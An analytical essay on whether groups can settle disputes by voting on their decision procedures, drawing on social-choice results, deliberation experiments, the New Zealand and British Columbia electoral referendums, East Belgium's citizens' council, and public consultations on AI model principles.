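The regress doesn't converge if each rule produces a different outcome. Here is an invented case with eleven people:

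| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a | b | c |
| 3 | a | c | b |
| 4 | b | c | a |
| 2 | c | b | a |

Plurality picks a, which has five first places. Borda picks b, with 23 points to 22 for c and 21 for a. Anti-plurality picks c, which only two people rank last. If the eleven people vote on which rule to use, each rule selects itself, as happened with the nineteen voters and their four rules. Every later vote has the same result. Suzuki and Horita call this a trivial deadlock.

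Six of the eleven prefer b to a, and six prefer b to c. So a group can deadlock even though one option would beat each of the others head to head.

Suzuki and Horita calculated how often deadlock happens in very large populations under two standard assumptions about voters. Under Impartial Culture, each voter picks one of the six possible rankings at random. Under Impartial Anonymous Culture, every way of dividing the voters among the six rankings is equally likely. The regress converges in 98.2% of cases under the first assumption and 98.8% under the second, and the remaining cases are deadlocks. At least two of the three rules disagree in about 46.5% of cases under Impartial Culture, so voting on the rules resolves about 96% of those disagreements.

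Those calculations rely on earlier work by Diss and Merlin, who asked a different question in *On the stability of a triplet of scoring rules* (2010). They called a menu stable if it always contains at least one rule that chooses itself, and calculated how likely this is for the same three rules. For a large population, the probability is about 84.5% under Impartial Culture. *On the stability of a scoring rules set under the IAC hypothesis* gives a figure of about 84.1% under the other assumption. A menu can pass this test without helping the group, as in the eleven-person deadlock, where all three rules choose themselves. In the fourteen-person example, none of the rules chooses itself, yet the regress converges.

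The 98% figures don't measure a particular town's chance of avoiding deadlock. Real voters don't pick their rankings at random, and a deadlock that is rare overall could be common among people with a particular pattern of disagreement.

### What the menu leaves out

Some menus avoid deadlock, at least in large populations, where exact ties are very unlikely. One such menu contains Borda, Hare's rule and Black's rule. With three options, Hare's rule eliminates the one with the fewest first places and holds a run-off between the other two. Black's rule picks the option that beats both others head to head, if there is one, and otherwise follows Borda. *Convergent Menus of Social Choice Rules* verifies by computer that these rules never pick three different options, though a short argument also shows it.

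Suppose Black's rule, Borda and Hare's rule each picked a different one of the three options. Since Black's rule and Borda disagree, some option, c, must beat both others head to head. Hare's rule didn't pick c, so c must have gone out in the first round. The Hare winner, b, then beat a in the run-off. That leaves a as the Borda winner, although it loses to both b and c. But an option's Borda score rises with the number of votes it gets in these two contests, so an option that loses both has a below-average score and can't be the Borda winner.

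*Convergent Menus of Social Choice Rules* also proves that the menu of plurality, Borda and anti-plurality can be expanded to remove the deadlock. Whoever chooses the extra rule therefore has some power. Suppose the eleven people add the Condorcet rule, which picks b. Borda also picks b, so everyone lists it just above the Condorcet rule. In the vote on rules, every rule except plurality now chooses Borda. That leaves only a and b as possible outcomes, and at the next level all four rules can lead to b, as long as the six people who prefer b put the same rule first.

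Suppose they add a different rule, under which the chair decides, and the chair is one of the five people who want a. Everyone slightly prefers plurality to letting the chair decide, even though both lead to a. The six who want to avoid a therefore put the chair's rule last, so nobody puts plurality last. Plurality wins the vote on rules whichever of the four rules the group uses. The regress converges on a, although six of the eleven prefer b.

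It also matters that plurality, Borda and anti-plurality all follow the majority when there are only two options. A rule that protects the status quo doesn't, which is why 55 supporters of the bypass could not lower a 60-vote threshold in an earlier example. If the choice is between a simple majority and a two-thirds requirement, and 60 residents want the bypass, whichever rule is already in use is kept at every level, even though only two outcomes are at stake.

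Even when the regress converges, the losing side may not accept the result. *Convergent Menus of Social Choice Rules* discusses the political scientist William Riker's reconstruction of voters' preferences in the 1860 US presidential election. Given those preferences, the regress with plurality, Borda and anti-plurality converges on Stephen Douglas. Abraham Lincoln won the actual election, and his supporters would hardly have given up the presidency because of hypothetical votes on voting rules.

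These results also assume that people judge rules only by their outcomes. The eleven people's slight preference for plurality over the chair's decision could only break a tie between rules that led to the same outcome. If the group wants its ranking of rules to match its ranking of outcomes exactly, it has to treat plurality and the chair's decision as equally good, even if all eleven dislike letting the chair decide. People who care strongly about procedures might accept a worse outcome to get a fairer vote. The convergence results don't cover them, or people whose preferences depend on the wording of the question.

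### When people change their minds

Convergence is harder to achieve when procedures change what people want. Suppose 40 of the 100 residents would support the bypass after either the panel or the forum, 40 would oppose it after either, and 20 would support it after the panel but oppose it after the forum. The bypass would then have 60 supporters after the panel and 60 opponents after the forum. If residents judge procedures by their results, the majority would prefer whichever procedure they had just used, and that procedure would win any vote on procedures held afterward.

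In the fourteen-person example, the group got past the disagreement because ten people preferred a to b whichever rule they used. The town has no such majority, because the procedure determines which side the 20 are on. How serious this is depends on how many people are like those 20, which only experiments can show.

Groups of like-minded people tend to become more extreme after discussion, which social psychologists call *group polarisation*. *Samtal om svenskan* (Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, 2018) describes two common explanations. One is that members hear mostly arguments for the view they already hold. The other is that they want the approval of a group that rewards strong statements of that view.

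*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes a study in which 63 people in Colorado discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. Each group contained people from only one city, so the study doesn't show what the same people would have concluded in mixed groups.

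### Like-minded and mixed groups in Finland

*Deliberation within and across Enclaves* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2013) reports a Finnish experiment that made that comparison. The researchers sent a survey on immigration to a random sample of 12,000 adults in the Turku region. They combined 14 questions into a scale from 0 (against immigration) to 14 (in favour) and left out people near the middle. A total of 86 sceptics and 121 supporters took part in a day of discussion. The researchers randomly assigned them to groups of about eight, which were either all from one side or had four people from each. Everyone received the same factual briefing, and every group had a trained moderator and written rules about respecting others, giving reasons and staying open to other views.

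The average scores were:

| Participants | Before | After | Three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in like-minded groups | 5.05 | 5.73 | 6.15 |
| Sceptics in mixed groups | 4.33 | 6.12 | 6.32 |
| Supporters in like-minded groups | 10.44 | 10.73 | 10.60 |
| Supporters in mixed groups | 9.95 | 9.90 | 10.04 |

Sceptics who talked only to other sceptics became more favourable to immigration, whereas group polarisation would have made them more hostile. Sceptics in mixed groups changed more, but they had started out more hostile. By the end of the day, the difference between the two sets of sceptics was small enough to be due to chance, and it was even smaller three weeks later. But with just over 40 people in each set, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

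The control group only filled in the surveys, yet its sceptics rose by 0.5 points and its supporters fell by 0.51. Grönlund and colleagues suggest that the surveys made people think about immigration. Another possible explanation is that the researchers had selected people with strong answers, and people who give unusually strong answers once tend to give milder ones the next time. The like-minded sceptics' rise of 0.67 is barely larger than the rise among the control group's sceptics. The like-minded supporters ended up about 0.8 points higher than if they had changed as the control group's supporters did, so they look more polarised than their small rise suggests.

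This comparison also has a weakness, because the participants may have been more open to persuasion than the control group. Of the 183 people invited from each side, 121 supporters but only 86 sceptics came, and the sceptics who stayed away were more hostile to immigration than those who came.

Whether the groups reached the same conclusion also depends on how we count. By the end of the day, 10 of the 42 sceptics in like-minded groups had crossed the middle of the scale, compared with 17 of the 44 in mixed groups. No supporter crossed in the other direction. If each group had decided by majority, the typical group of sceptics would have decided against immigration and the typical mixed group in favour. But if we pool everyone's views and give the two sides equal weight, 62% were on the favourable side after like-minded discussion and 69% after mixed discussion. Three weeks later, the figures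 were 69% and 70%.

These percentages describe positions on a scale rather than votes on a law, but they suggest that a town could let people talk in like-minded groups and reach much the same result as with mixed groups, if it counted all the votes together afterwards. If the town let one like-minded group decide, the result would depend heavily on the people it had put in that group.

### Learning or going along

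It is also unclear why the sceptics changed their minds. According to Anicker, the data in most deliberation studies fit two explanations. Participants may have learned something, or they may have conformed to the majority of their group.

Going along with the majority doesn't explain the Finnish results well. The mixed groups started with four people on each side, and sceptics in like-minded groups moved away from their group's view. Gains in factual knowledge don't explain the results well either. The share of correct answers to questions about immigration rose from 43% to 63%, by similar amounts in all four sets of participants, but people who learned more were no more likely to change their opinion. Participants may have learned things the questions didn't measure, such as what immigration is like for an immigrant. Sceptics who had an immigrant in their group moved about 0.8 points further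 in favour of immigration than other sceptics, after allowing for the type of group.

The setting may also have pushed people in one direction. Rules that stress respect and openness could make it awkward to speak against immigration, even among like-minded people, so participants may have changed what they were willing to say rather than what they thought. The change lasted at least three weeks, which is some evidence against this, but participants were still answering the same researchers.

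*What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2017) studied individual participants in a Finnish deliberation experiment on immigration. People who became more extreme had much the same social backgrounds, knowledge and emotions as people who became more moderate. An organiser therefore can't easily predict from these characteristics how a participant will respond to a procedure.

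Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues also question the habit of treating polarisation as suspicious and moderation as desirable. If a group that mildly opposes the bypass learns that the road would flood every winter, its members should oppose it more strongly. An organiser who rejects any procedure that makes opinions more extreme could reject one that helps people learn.

### The same groups with and without rules

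Moderation and discussion rules might explain why the Finnish groups behaved differently from the Colorado ones, but the countries and issues also differed. A later Finnish experiment varied only the rules. In 2014, 187 Finnish speakers discussed the status of Swedish, the country's second official language, in groups of people who shared their view of it. Half of the groups had discussion rules and a moderator, while the other half talked freely.

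Lindell and colleagues report that opinions tended to become more extreme in groups that talked freely, and that rules and a moderator could prevent this. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) reaches the same conclusion from face-to-face and online discussions about a linguistic minority. The two articles probably draw on the same project, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

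This is the clearest evidence that the procedure can lead similar people to different conclusions. The researchers assigned people to the two kinds of discussion at random, so the difference is unlikely to come from who was in the groups. Lindell and colleagues did not try to separate the effects of the rules from those of the moderator. They say a moderator in a like-minded group should encourage members to examine their own arguments and to consider that people outside the group may have good reasons to disagree. If the moderator does this well, members give the missing side some consideration, which may be why the composition of the groups mattered so little in the Turku experiment.

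The finding is encouraging for a town that plans to use a moderated procedure. In a laboratory experiment described earlier, both like-minded and mixed groups also moved towards fairer divisions of money. But moderation can also create differences, as the biased moderators did at Yale. And agreement between moderated groups may partly result from things they share, such as a briefing or expectations about polite conversation.

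### Briefings and mediators

Deliberative Polls can change people's opinions substantially. Anicker notes ample evidence that these polls increase knowledge and political interest and make participants more liberal and tolerant. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that in one deliberation involving Democrats and Republicans, support among the Democrats for a government bond for every newborn child fell from 62% to 21% after they considered its cost.

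A drop of 41 points turned a clear majority into a small minority, so it mattered a great deal whether these Democrats deliberated at all. That doesn't mean two ways of deliberating would have given different results. Any competent briefing would mention the cost of such a programme, so several procedures might have produced the same drop. But a briefing that compared the cost with that of other programmes, or emphasised the benefits to the children more, might have produced a smaller drop. To find out, the organisers would have to give different briefings to randomly chosen groups.

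Researchers can also vary who writes the group's conclusion. In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. The system drafted a statement of what they had in common, then revised it after the members criticised it. Members preferred its statements to those written by human mediators, and the members' views tended to move closer together.

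People can prefer one statement to another because it is clearer or fairer to the minority, even if the policy is the same in both. To assess the regress, we would need to know whether the two mediators would lead a group to different decisions. That could easily happen when several compromises are acceptable. Suppose eight residents could all live with either a bypass with noise barriers or a lorry ban and no bypass. A mediator could win everyone's approval for whichever compromise it drafted, so we could infer little from that approval about what another mediator would have proposed. Researchers could test this by giving the same written opinions to several mediators, human and artificial, and comparing the policies they recommend.

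### When the choice of procedure makes no difference

People will reach the same decision under two procedures if the majority is larger than the difference the procedures make to their opinions. If 75 residents oppose the bypass after a panel, and using a forum instead would change that number by at most 15, residents would reject the bypass in the forum too. For the same reason, biased moderation at Yale moved many votes without giving the less popular option a majority.

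Procedures are also more likely to lead to similar conclusions when they have most of their parts in common. The like-minded and mixed groups in Turku had the same briefing, rules and amount of time. A town could expect similar results from two moderated forums, one held on a Saturday and one on a Sunday. It would have less reason to expect them from an expert-briefed panel and an open forum without a moderator.

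Whether a panel and a forum reach different conclusions also depends on whether residents disagree about facts or values. If they disagree mainly about how much traffic a bypass would remove, a panel and a forum that see the same good evidence should move towards the same estimate. But if they disagree about whether a quieter town centre is worth the loss of a meadow, shared evidence may leave them as divided as before, and the order of the speakers or the mood of the discussion may have more influence.

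The choice of question can change which side appears to have won. In the survey that Lindell and colleagues used to recruit participants, 60% of Finnish speakers agreed that Swedish was an essential part of Finnish society, but 73% thought studying it should be voluntary. The organizers of one procedure might ask about the value of Swedish and report that the public supports it, while the organizers of another might ask about compulsory lessons and report the opposite. Both would have recorded people's views accurately. A town therefore has to check that two procedures used the same question before comparing their results.

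Even two runs of the same procedure can diverge. Anicker draws on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who argued that everything people say in a procedure becomes part of its history and limits what they can say later. A resident who opposes the bypass early on may be embarrassed to support it later. The discussion may go differently if the first few speakers happen to be opponents rather than supporters.

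An organiser usually can't tell in advance whether the panel and the forum will agree about the bypass. A lopsided opinion poll isn't enough to predict this, since the Democrats' 62% support for the child bond did not last through deliberation. The town could run both procedures and act only on a shared result, but that is expensive. It could instead run one and check the result for warning signs, such as a narrow majority or participants who changed sides during the day. The town has little reason to worry about the choice of procedure if 85 residents reject the bypass and hardly anyone has changed sides. But if the vote is 52 to 48 after 20 people have changed their minds, the losing side can reasonably suspect that another procedure would have given a different result.

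## What happened when participants were given a say over the rules

Governments and AI companies have sometimes let the public influence rules that officials or staff would normally write. In every case below, someone had set part of the procedure beforehand, and in British Columbia that part determined the result.

Two of the cases concern electoral systems. A general election is a choice at level 1, so a referendum on the electoral system is a choice at level 2. Whoever sets the referendum's options, wording and threshold chooses at level 3.

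### New Zealand's two referendums

New Zealand used to elect its parliament by first-past-the-post, under which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins the seat. A Royal Commission recommended a referendum on replacing it with a mixed-member proportional system (MMP), which combines local seats with others that bring each party's total close to its share of the vote. A parliamentary committee disagreed with the Commission, but according to ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, political pressure eventually led to two referendums.

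The first referendum, in September 1992, had a two-part ballot. Part A asked whether to keep first-past-the-post or change to another system. Part B asked which of four alternatives voters would prefer if the system changed. The Commission had discussed all four, and voters could not add a fifth. The vote was not binding, but the government promised that if a majority wanted change, a second, binding vote would set the most popular alternative against first-past-the-post. Te Ara's *Results of the 1992 and 2011 indicative referendums*, part of a national encyclopedia, reports that 84.7% voted for change and that 70.5% chose MMP in Part B.

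Given that second figure, using plurality, a run-off or head-to-head comparisons would have produced the same winner, because an option that more than half of the voters put first wins under all three. A different list of alternatives might have changed the result.

The second referendum, in 1993, was a choice between first-past-the-post and MMP. Parliament had already passed a law to introduce MMP. According to *The 1993 referendum*, this law would automatically replace the old one if a majority voted for change. The official count in the New Zealand Gazette's *Electoral Results and Indecent Publications* was 1,032,941 votes (53.9%) for MMP and 884,962 (46.1%) for first-past-the-post.

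Support for change appeared to fall by 31 points in 14 months, but voters were answering different questions. Someone who wanted a system other than MMP could vote for change in 1992 and for first-past-the-post in 1993. The voters also differed, since only 55% of those registered voted in 1992, while the 1993 vote coincided with a general election. A government that had treated the 84.7% vote for change as approval of MMP would have greatly overstated support for it.

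The government held another referendum in 2011, after 15 years of elections under MMP, and 57.8% voted to keep the system. These voters knew MMP from experience, and the older ones could compare it with first-past-the-post. That makes their approval more informative than that of people who have only known one procedure. Roberts, in *2011 referendum ballot paper*, notes that almost a third of voters gave no preference in Part B. Of those who did, 46.7% chose first-past-the-post. Since that was less than half, the method of counting Part B could have affected which system challenged MMP if most voters had rejected MMP in Part A.

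### A citizens' assembly that wrote its own ballot question

In 2004, the 161 members of British Columbia's Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform spent eleven months deciding whether the Canadian province should replace first-past-the-post, and with what.

Others had designed the Assembly. The government commissioned a plan from Gordon Gibson, and the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform's *Summary of Recommendations* lists his proposals beside the government's decisions. Gibson wanted people at local selection meetings to elect members from among themselves. The government chose a random draw instead, because an election would encourage campaigning. Gibson also wanted the chair to be able to add up to 21 members if the group was unrepresentative. The government refused and doubled the membership to two people per district, expecting that a larger group would not need additions.

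This expectation proved wrong. None of the 158 members drawn came from the province's First Nations. The chair had no power to correct this, so the government had to amend the Assembly's terms to add two Aboriginal members. The members were also unusually willing to take part. The organisers sent 23,034 letters, and only 1,715 people, about 7%, replied that they were interested.

The Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform's *Terms of Reference and Duties of the Chair* limited the members to one subject, how votes become seats. The members had to decide by majority vote and could not appeal the chair's procedural decisions. They could adopt their own rules of procedure at the first meeting, but the chair drafted these rules, which had to be consistent with the terms of reference.

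In the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly, small discussion groups at first reported a common view to the full Assembly. According to the technical volume of the Assembly's report, *Making Every Vote Count* (2004), many members felt that this under-represented minorities and oversimplified the arguments. They kept the groups for discussion but ended the group reports, so that each member brought their own view to the full Assembly. They noticed the fault by using the procedure, and would have found it hard to spot in a draft at the first meeting.

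The members also agreed on three criteria for an electoral system: proportional results, effective local representation and greater choice for voters. These criteria left two options, MMP and the single transferable vote (STV). Under STV, voters in a district with several seats rank the candidates. If a voter's favourite cannot win, or has more votes than needed, some or all of that vote passes to the next candidate on the voter's list.

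The Assembly designed a version of each system and then held three votes. It preferred STV to MMP by 123 to 31. The next day it voted against keeping first-past-the-post by 142 to 11, and in favour of recommending STV by 146 to 7. In the flying club described earlier, whoever set the order of the votes could choose the winner. Here the order probably made no difference, because large majorities preferred STV to both of its rivals. The earlier agreement on criteria mattered more, since it had already eliminated all the other systems.

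The members kept to their instructions, unlike the framers in Philadelphia in 1787. Many people at the public hearings complained about the power of political parties. The final report, *Making Every Vote Count* (2004), mentions these complaints but makes no recommendations about them.

The members then got to word the question for the whole province. It asked voters whether to adopt the Assembly's version of STV, "as recommended by the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform", and didn't name the existing system. Sceptics usually complain about how officials frame a question, but here the participants chose the framing. The wording may have won votes from people who trusted a group of ordinary citizens, though nobody tested an alternative.

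### The sixty per cent threshold

The legislature, not the Assembly's members, decided how many votes their proposal would need. It set the threshold in the *Electoral Reform Referendum Act*, which became law on 20 May 2004, months before the Assembly chose STV. The result would bind the government only if the proposal won at least 60% of valid votes and a majority in at least 48 of the 79 districts. The province's ordinary referendum law required only a simple majority.

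In the May 2005 vote, the proposal won 57.69% of valid votes and a majority in 77 districts, according to Elections BC's *Report of the Chief Electoral Officer* (2006). It easily met the second condition but missed the first by 2.31 points. With about 1.7 million valid votes, it would have passed if some 39,000 people had voted yes instead of no.

The threshold, the fixed part of the procedure, therefore decided the result. British Columbia would have adopted STV under the threshold New Zealand used in 1993, and New Zealand would have kept first-past-the-post under British Columbia's. The campaigns might have gone differently under other thresholds, but both votes were close enough for the threshold to matter.

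According to the record on openparliament.ca, British Columbia's chief electoral officer explained that legislators did not want the cities to decide the matter alone and thought such a large change to democracy needed more than a bare majority. The first reason supports the district condition, which the proposal met. The second better supports the 60% threshold, because a narrow majority could otherwise rewrite the rules to suit itself. But a high threshold also protects those who benefit from the existing rules.

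The legislature had unanimously approved the conditions for the referendum, but that vote is limited evidence of broad support because the legislature was elected under first-past-the-post. In the 2001 election, the opposition won 42% of the vote and only 2 of the 79 seats. The governing party won about 58%, which would not have met the threshold it had set for the referendum. The Tyee (2005), a Canadian news site, pointed out that STV received more votes in the referendum than that party had in 2001.

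Supporters of reform denied that the referendum had failed. They had a point, because the threshold determined only when the government had to act, and it could still have introduced STV with 57.69% support. Instead, it held a second referendum in 2009, and STV lost. A later government required only a simple majority in a 2018 referendum. The Fraser Institute's *Next year's referendum on electoral reform in B.C* criticised this threshold as too low for such a fundamental change. Voters kept first-past-the-post again, so the threshold did not affect the result this time.

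### Whether other people should accept the participants' judgement

The Assembly's members approved STV almost unanimously after months of study that most voters had not done. Elections BC counted 46,607 rejected ballots in the referendum, compared with 11,926 in the election on the same day, and suggests that many people left the referendum ballot blank. It also cites a poll in which 53% of those who voted no said they did so because they did not feel knowledgeable.

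Lafont thinks this gap between participants and everyone else is a serious problem for mini-publics. In her book *Democracy Without Shortcuts*, she argues that people should be able to endorse the laws they have to obey. The members of a mini-public may have changed their minds for good reasons, but other citizens have not been through the same process. Requiring those citizens to accept its conclusions anyway would demand what she calls "blind deference". The objection also applies to the rules of procedure that the members in British Columbia adopted, because the members could speak only for themselves and no other voter had approved them.

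Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, replies that most deference isn't blind. Passengers on a sinking ship obey the captain partly because they see that somebody needs to coordinate the evacuation. Patients follow a doctor's advice because they judge that the doctor knows more than they do. Goodin evaluates deference by whether people use their own judgement in deciding whom to trust.

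Goodin's political example is a Deliberative Poll held before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Many participants arrived wanting a direct election for president, so they opposed having the president chosen by a two-thirds vote of Parliament. They changed their minds after concluding that only the parties could afford a national campaign, which would make a party politician more likely to win a direct election. Goodin thinks someone who had shared their original view could reasonably learn from this change.

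He agrees with Lafont that this doesn't justify simply adopting the majority's decision, since the majority may consist of people with quite different values. A voter should consider how people who started with the voter's own views responded. In British Columbia, this distinction matters much less, because only 7 of the 153 who voted opposed recommending STV. Any group of 15 or more of those 153, whatever its members had in common, therefore contained a majority in favour. A voter might still doubt that people who volunteer for months of meetings about electoral systems are much like them.

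Lafont and Goodin also disagree about what makes deference blind. Lafont says it is blind if citizens cannot control the people they defer to. Goodin treats control as a separate requirement. The referendum gave voters control, because they could reject the proposal. But someone who voted yes without knowing anything about the Assembly would still have been deferring blindly in Goodin's sense.

Goodin extends his argument to procedures. Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor proved in 1969 that, under certain conditions, majority rule maximises how often a person gets their way. Someone who accepts this proof and believes the conditions hold has a reason to abide by majority decisions, even those they dislike. Goodin says such a person governs themselves on two levels, by helping to choose the decision rule and then by voting under it.

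Goodin argues that Lafont's view also depends on citizens endorsing the process. She accepts that not everyone will agree with every law, as long as citizens can contest laws and demand reasons for them. But if endorsing a process can make up for rejecting its outcome, it becomes more important to know who has endorsed the process. Goodin doesn't think people have to defer if the reasons for deferring don't move them. On his view, a resident of British Columbia who saw no reason for the 60% threshold could therefore reject it, and nobody had asked the voters about it.

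Giving every such objector a remedy would cause a different problem. Goodin complains that Lafont seems to let each citizen judge which decisions violate fundamental rights. If that judgement could cancel a law, people could block almost any law by claiming that it violated a right they considered fundamental. If it only entitled them to a further explanation, they might gain very little. Lafont could answer that repeated demands for reasons sometimes change a majority's mind, but the existing decision stands until they do.

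### A permanent council in East Belgium

In 2019, the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking Community set up a permanent system that lets citizens choose an assembly's subject, which a one-off assembly like British Columbia's can't do. A citizens' council, drawn mainly from people who have served in earlier assemblies, chooses a topic and decides the next assembly's size and duration. A separate group, drawn by lot, then discusses the topic and makes recommendations.

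The council gives citizens a continuing say over parts of the deliberation procedure, which is a level 2 power. Its members set the agenda but don't write the recommendations, so a member who favours a particular policy can get it discussed but can't draft the conclusions. Members also have direct experience of an assembly, so if its meetings were too short or too large, they can plan the next ones differently.

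Parliament settled the rest in the decree that created the council and defined its powers. Politicians have to respond to the council's recommendations but can reject them. Anyone who wants the council to work differently has to persuade parliament to change the decree. In practice, the regress of authority ends with parliament, whose members were elected under existing law.

The council's choice of topics could also introduce bias. People who enjoyed an assembly may prefer subjects that suit assemblies, and those who disliked it are less likely to join the council. That would be a weaker version of the problem with self-ratifying procedures, because the people reviewing the procedure have all been through it and were willing to come back.

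### Public input on how AI systems behave

Some AI companies have asked the public to help write the documents that set out how their models should behave. An early example was Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles for judging their answers. The two organisations asked a sample of American adults what should be on the list.

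The participants used Polis, an online platform where people agree or disagree with short statements and can add their own, so they could propose new principles. The organisers decided whom to recruit and screened for some familiarity with AI. They also wrote the seed statements that the first participants saw, removed some of the submitted statements, and turned the most widely supported of the rest into a constitution. Anthropic then used the constitution to train a research model, which it compared with a model trained on principles its own staff had written.

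The method of selecting statements was particularly important. Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and its measure of consensus roughly multiplies together the share of each group that agrees. Suppose there are 70 people in one group and 30 in the other (these figures are invented):

| Statement | Agree in the group of 70 | Agree in the group of 30 | Total | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
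| A | 65 | 5 | 70 | 0.15 |
| B | 42 | 20 | 62 | 0.40 |

Statement A wins on a simple count, while B wins on the consensus score. B's majority support in both groups is a good reason to prefer it. But both rules are reasonable, and the organisers chose between them without asking the participants.

In 2025, OpenAI compared public opinion with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It recruited people in many countries, showed them possible answers to questions on contested subjects, and asked them to rank the answers and explain why. It then looked for places where their preferences conflicted with the Model Spec. OpenAI made some changes in response, postponed others, and rejected some.

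OpenAI's participants had less control over the agenda than those in the Anthropic project, because OpenAI supplied both the questions and the answers. They could explain their rankings, but the company decided which disagreements should change the document. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments, by contrast, could criticise a draft of their group's statement and have it revised.

Neither company asked its participants to approve the sample, the starting material, the method of combining answers or the use of the results. The participants gave their views on the outcome (level 1), while the organisers kept control of almost all of the procedure (level 2). Even unanimous support for a principle would therefore not have shown that participants approved of how the company consulted them.

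It is harder to say whether the results depended on these choices. To find out, a company could give different seed statements to randomly chosen groups, or apply several selection rules to the same votes. The second test would cost little because it needs no new participants. If the rules selected nearly the same principles, the choice of rule would matter little.

### How far up each case went

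Aviv Ovadya and colleagues have proposed a framework called Democracy Levels for judging how democratic the control of an AI system is. These levels are different from the numbered levels of choice used so far. The framework ranks arrangements by how much power an organisation has handed to a democratic process. At the lowest level, the organisation decides everything. At higher levels, a public process advises the organisation, and at higher levels still, it makes binding decisions. The most demanding levels also give the public process control over when it is used and how it works.

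On this view, consulting people about a document is an early step, and control over the process comes late. This usefully corrects companies that call any public survey democratic. But an organisation can give people some control over a process long before it makes the results binding. British Columbia's members redesigned their discussions and wrote a ballot question, although their recommendation was only advice. New Zealand's voters made a binding decision in 1993, but their only control over the ballot was having picked MMP from four alternatives the year before.

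| Case | What participants chose | What others had fixed | Who fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, voters | The electoral system, and which alternative faced first-past-the-post in 1993 | The list of four alternatives and the threshold | Government and parliament |
| British Columbia, Assembly members | The proposal, the ballot question and parts of their own procedure | The subject, the selection of members and majority voting | Government |
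| British Columbia, voters | Whether to support the proposal | The 60% threshold and the district condition | Legislature |
| East Belgium, council and assemblies | Topics, the size and length of assemblies, and recommendations | The council's powers and the final decision | Parliament |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Principles for a model, including new ones | The sample, the seed statements and the selection rule | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project |
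| OpenAI | Rankings of answers | The sample, the questions and the use of the results | OpenAI |

Participants had the most say in the British Columbia Assembly. Its members made a recommendation at level 2, and at level 3 they controlled the wording of the referendum and much of how they reached their proposal. But the legislature controlled the threshold, another level 3 rule. Controlling one rule is therefore much less useful if somebody else controls another rule at the same level. New Zealand's voters had less power at level 3, where they could only pick one alternative from a list others had drawn up. They still got the system most of them voted for, because parliament had set a threshold that a simple majority could meet.

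Each of these processes stopped at a body that already had the power to decide, either a legislature in the civic cases or the company that owned the model in the AI cases. None stopped because a procedure had chosen itself or because the remaining options all led to the same result. The legislatures were elected, so voters who disliked the rules could try to replace the people who had written them, but members of the public who dislike a company's selection rule have no comparable vote.

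There were also practical reasons to stop. The British Columbia Assembly had to report by 15 December 2004, and a debate about who should set the referendum's threshold could have used up much of its year. Goodin similarly says that the drawbacks of keeping every question open can justify settling some of them for a time. These are reasons to stop somewhere, but they don't show that the legislature should have set the threshold. The Assembly's members could have voted on it in an afternoon, though they would have had an obvious interest in a low threshold.
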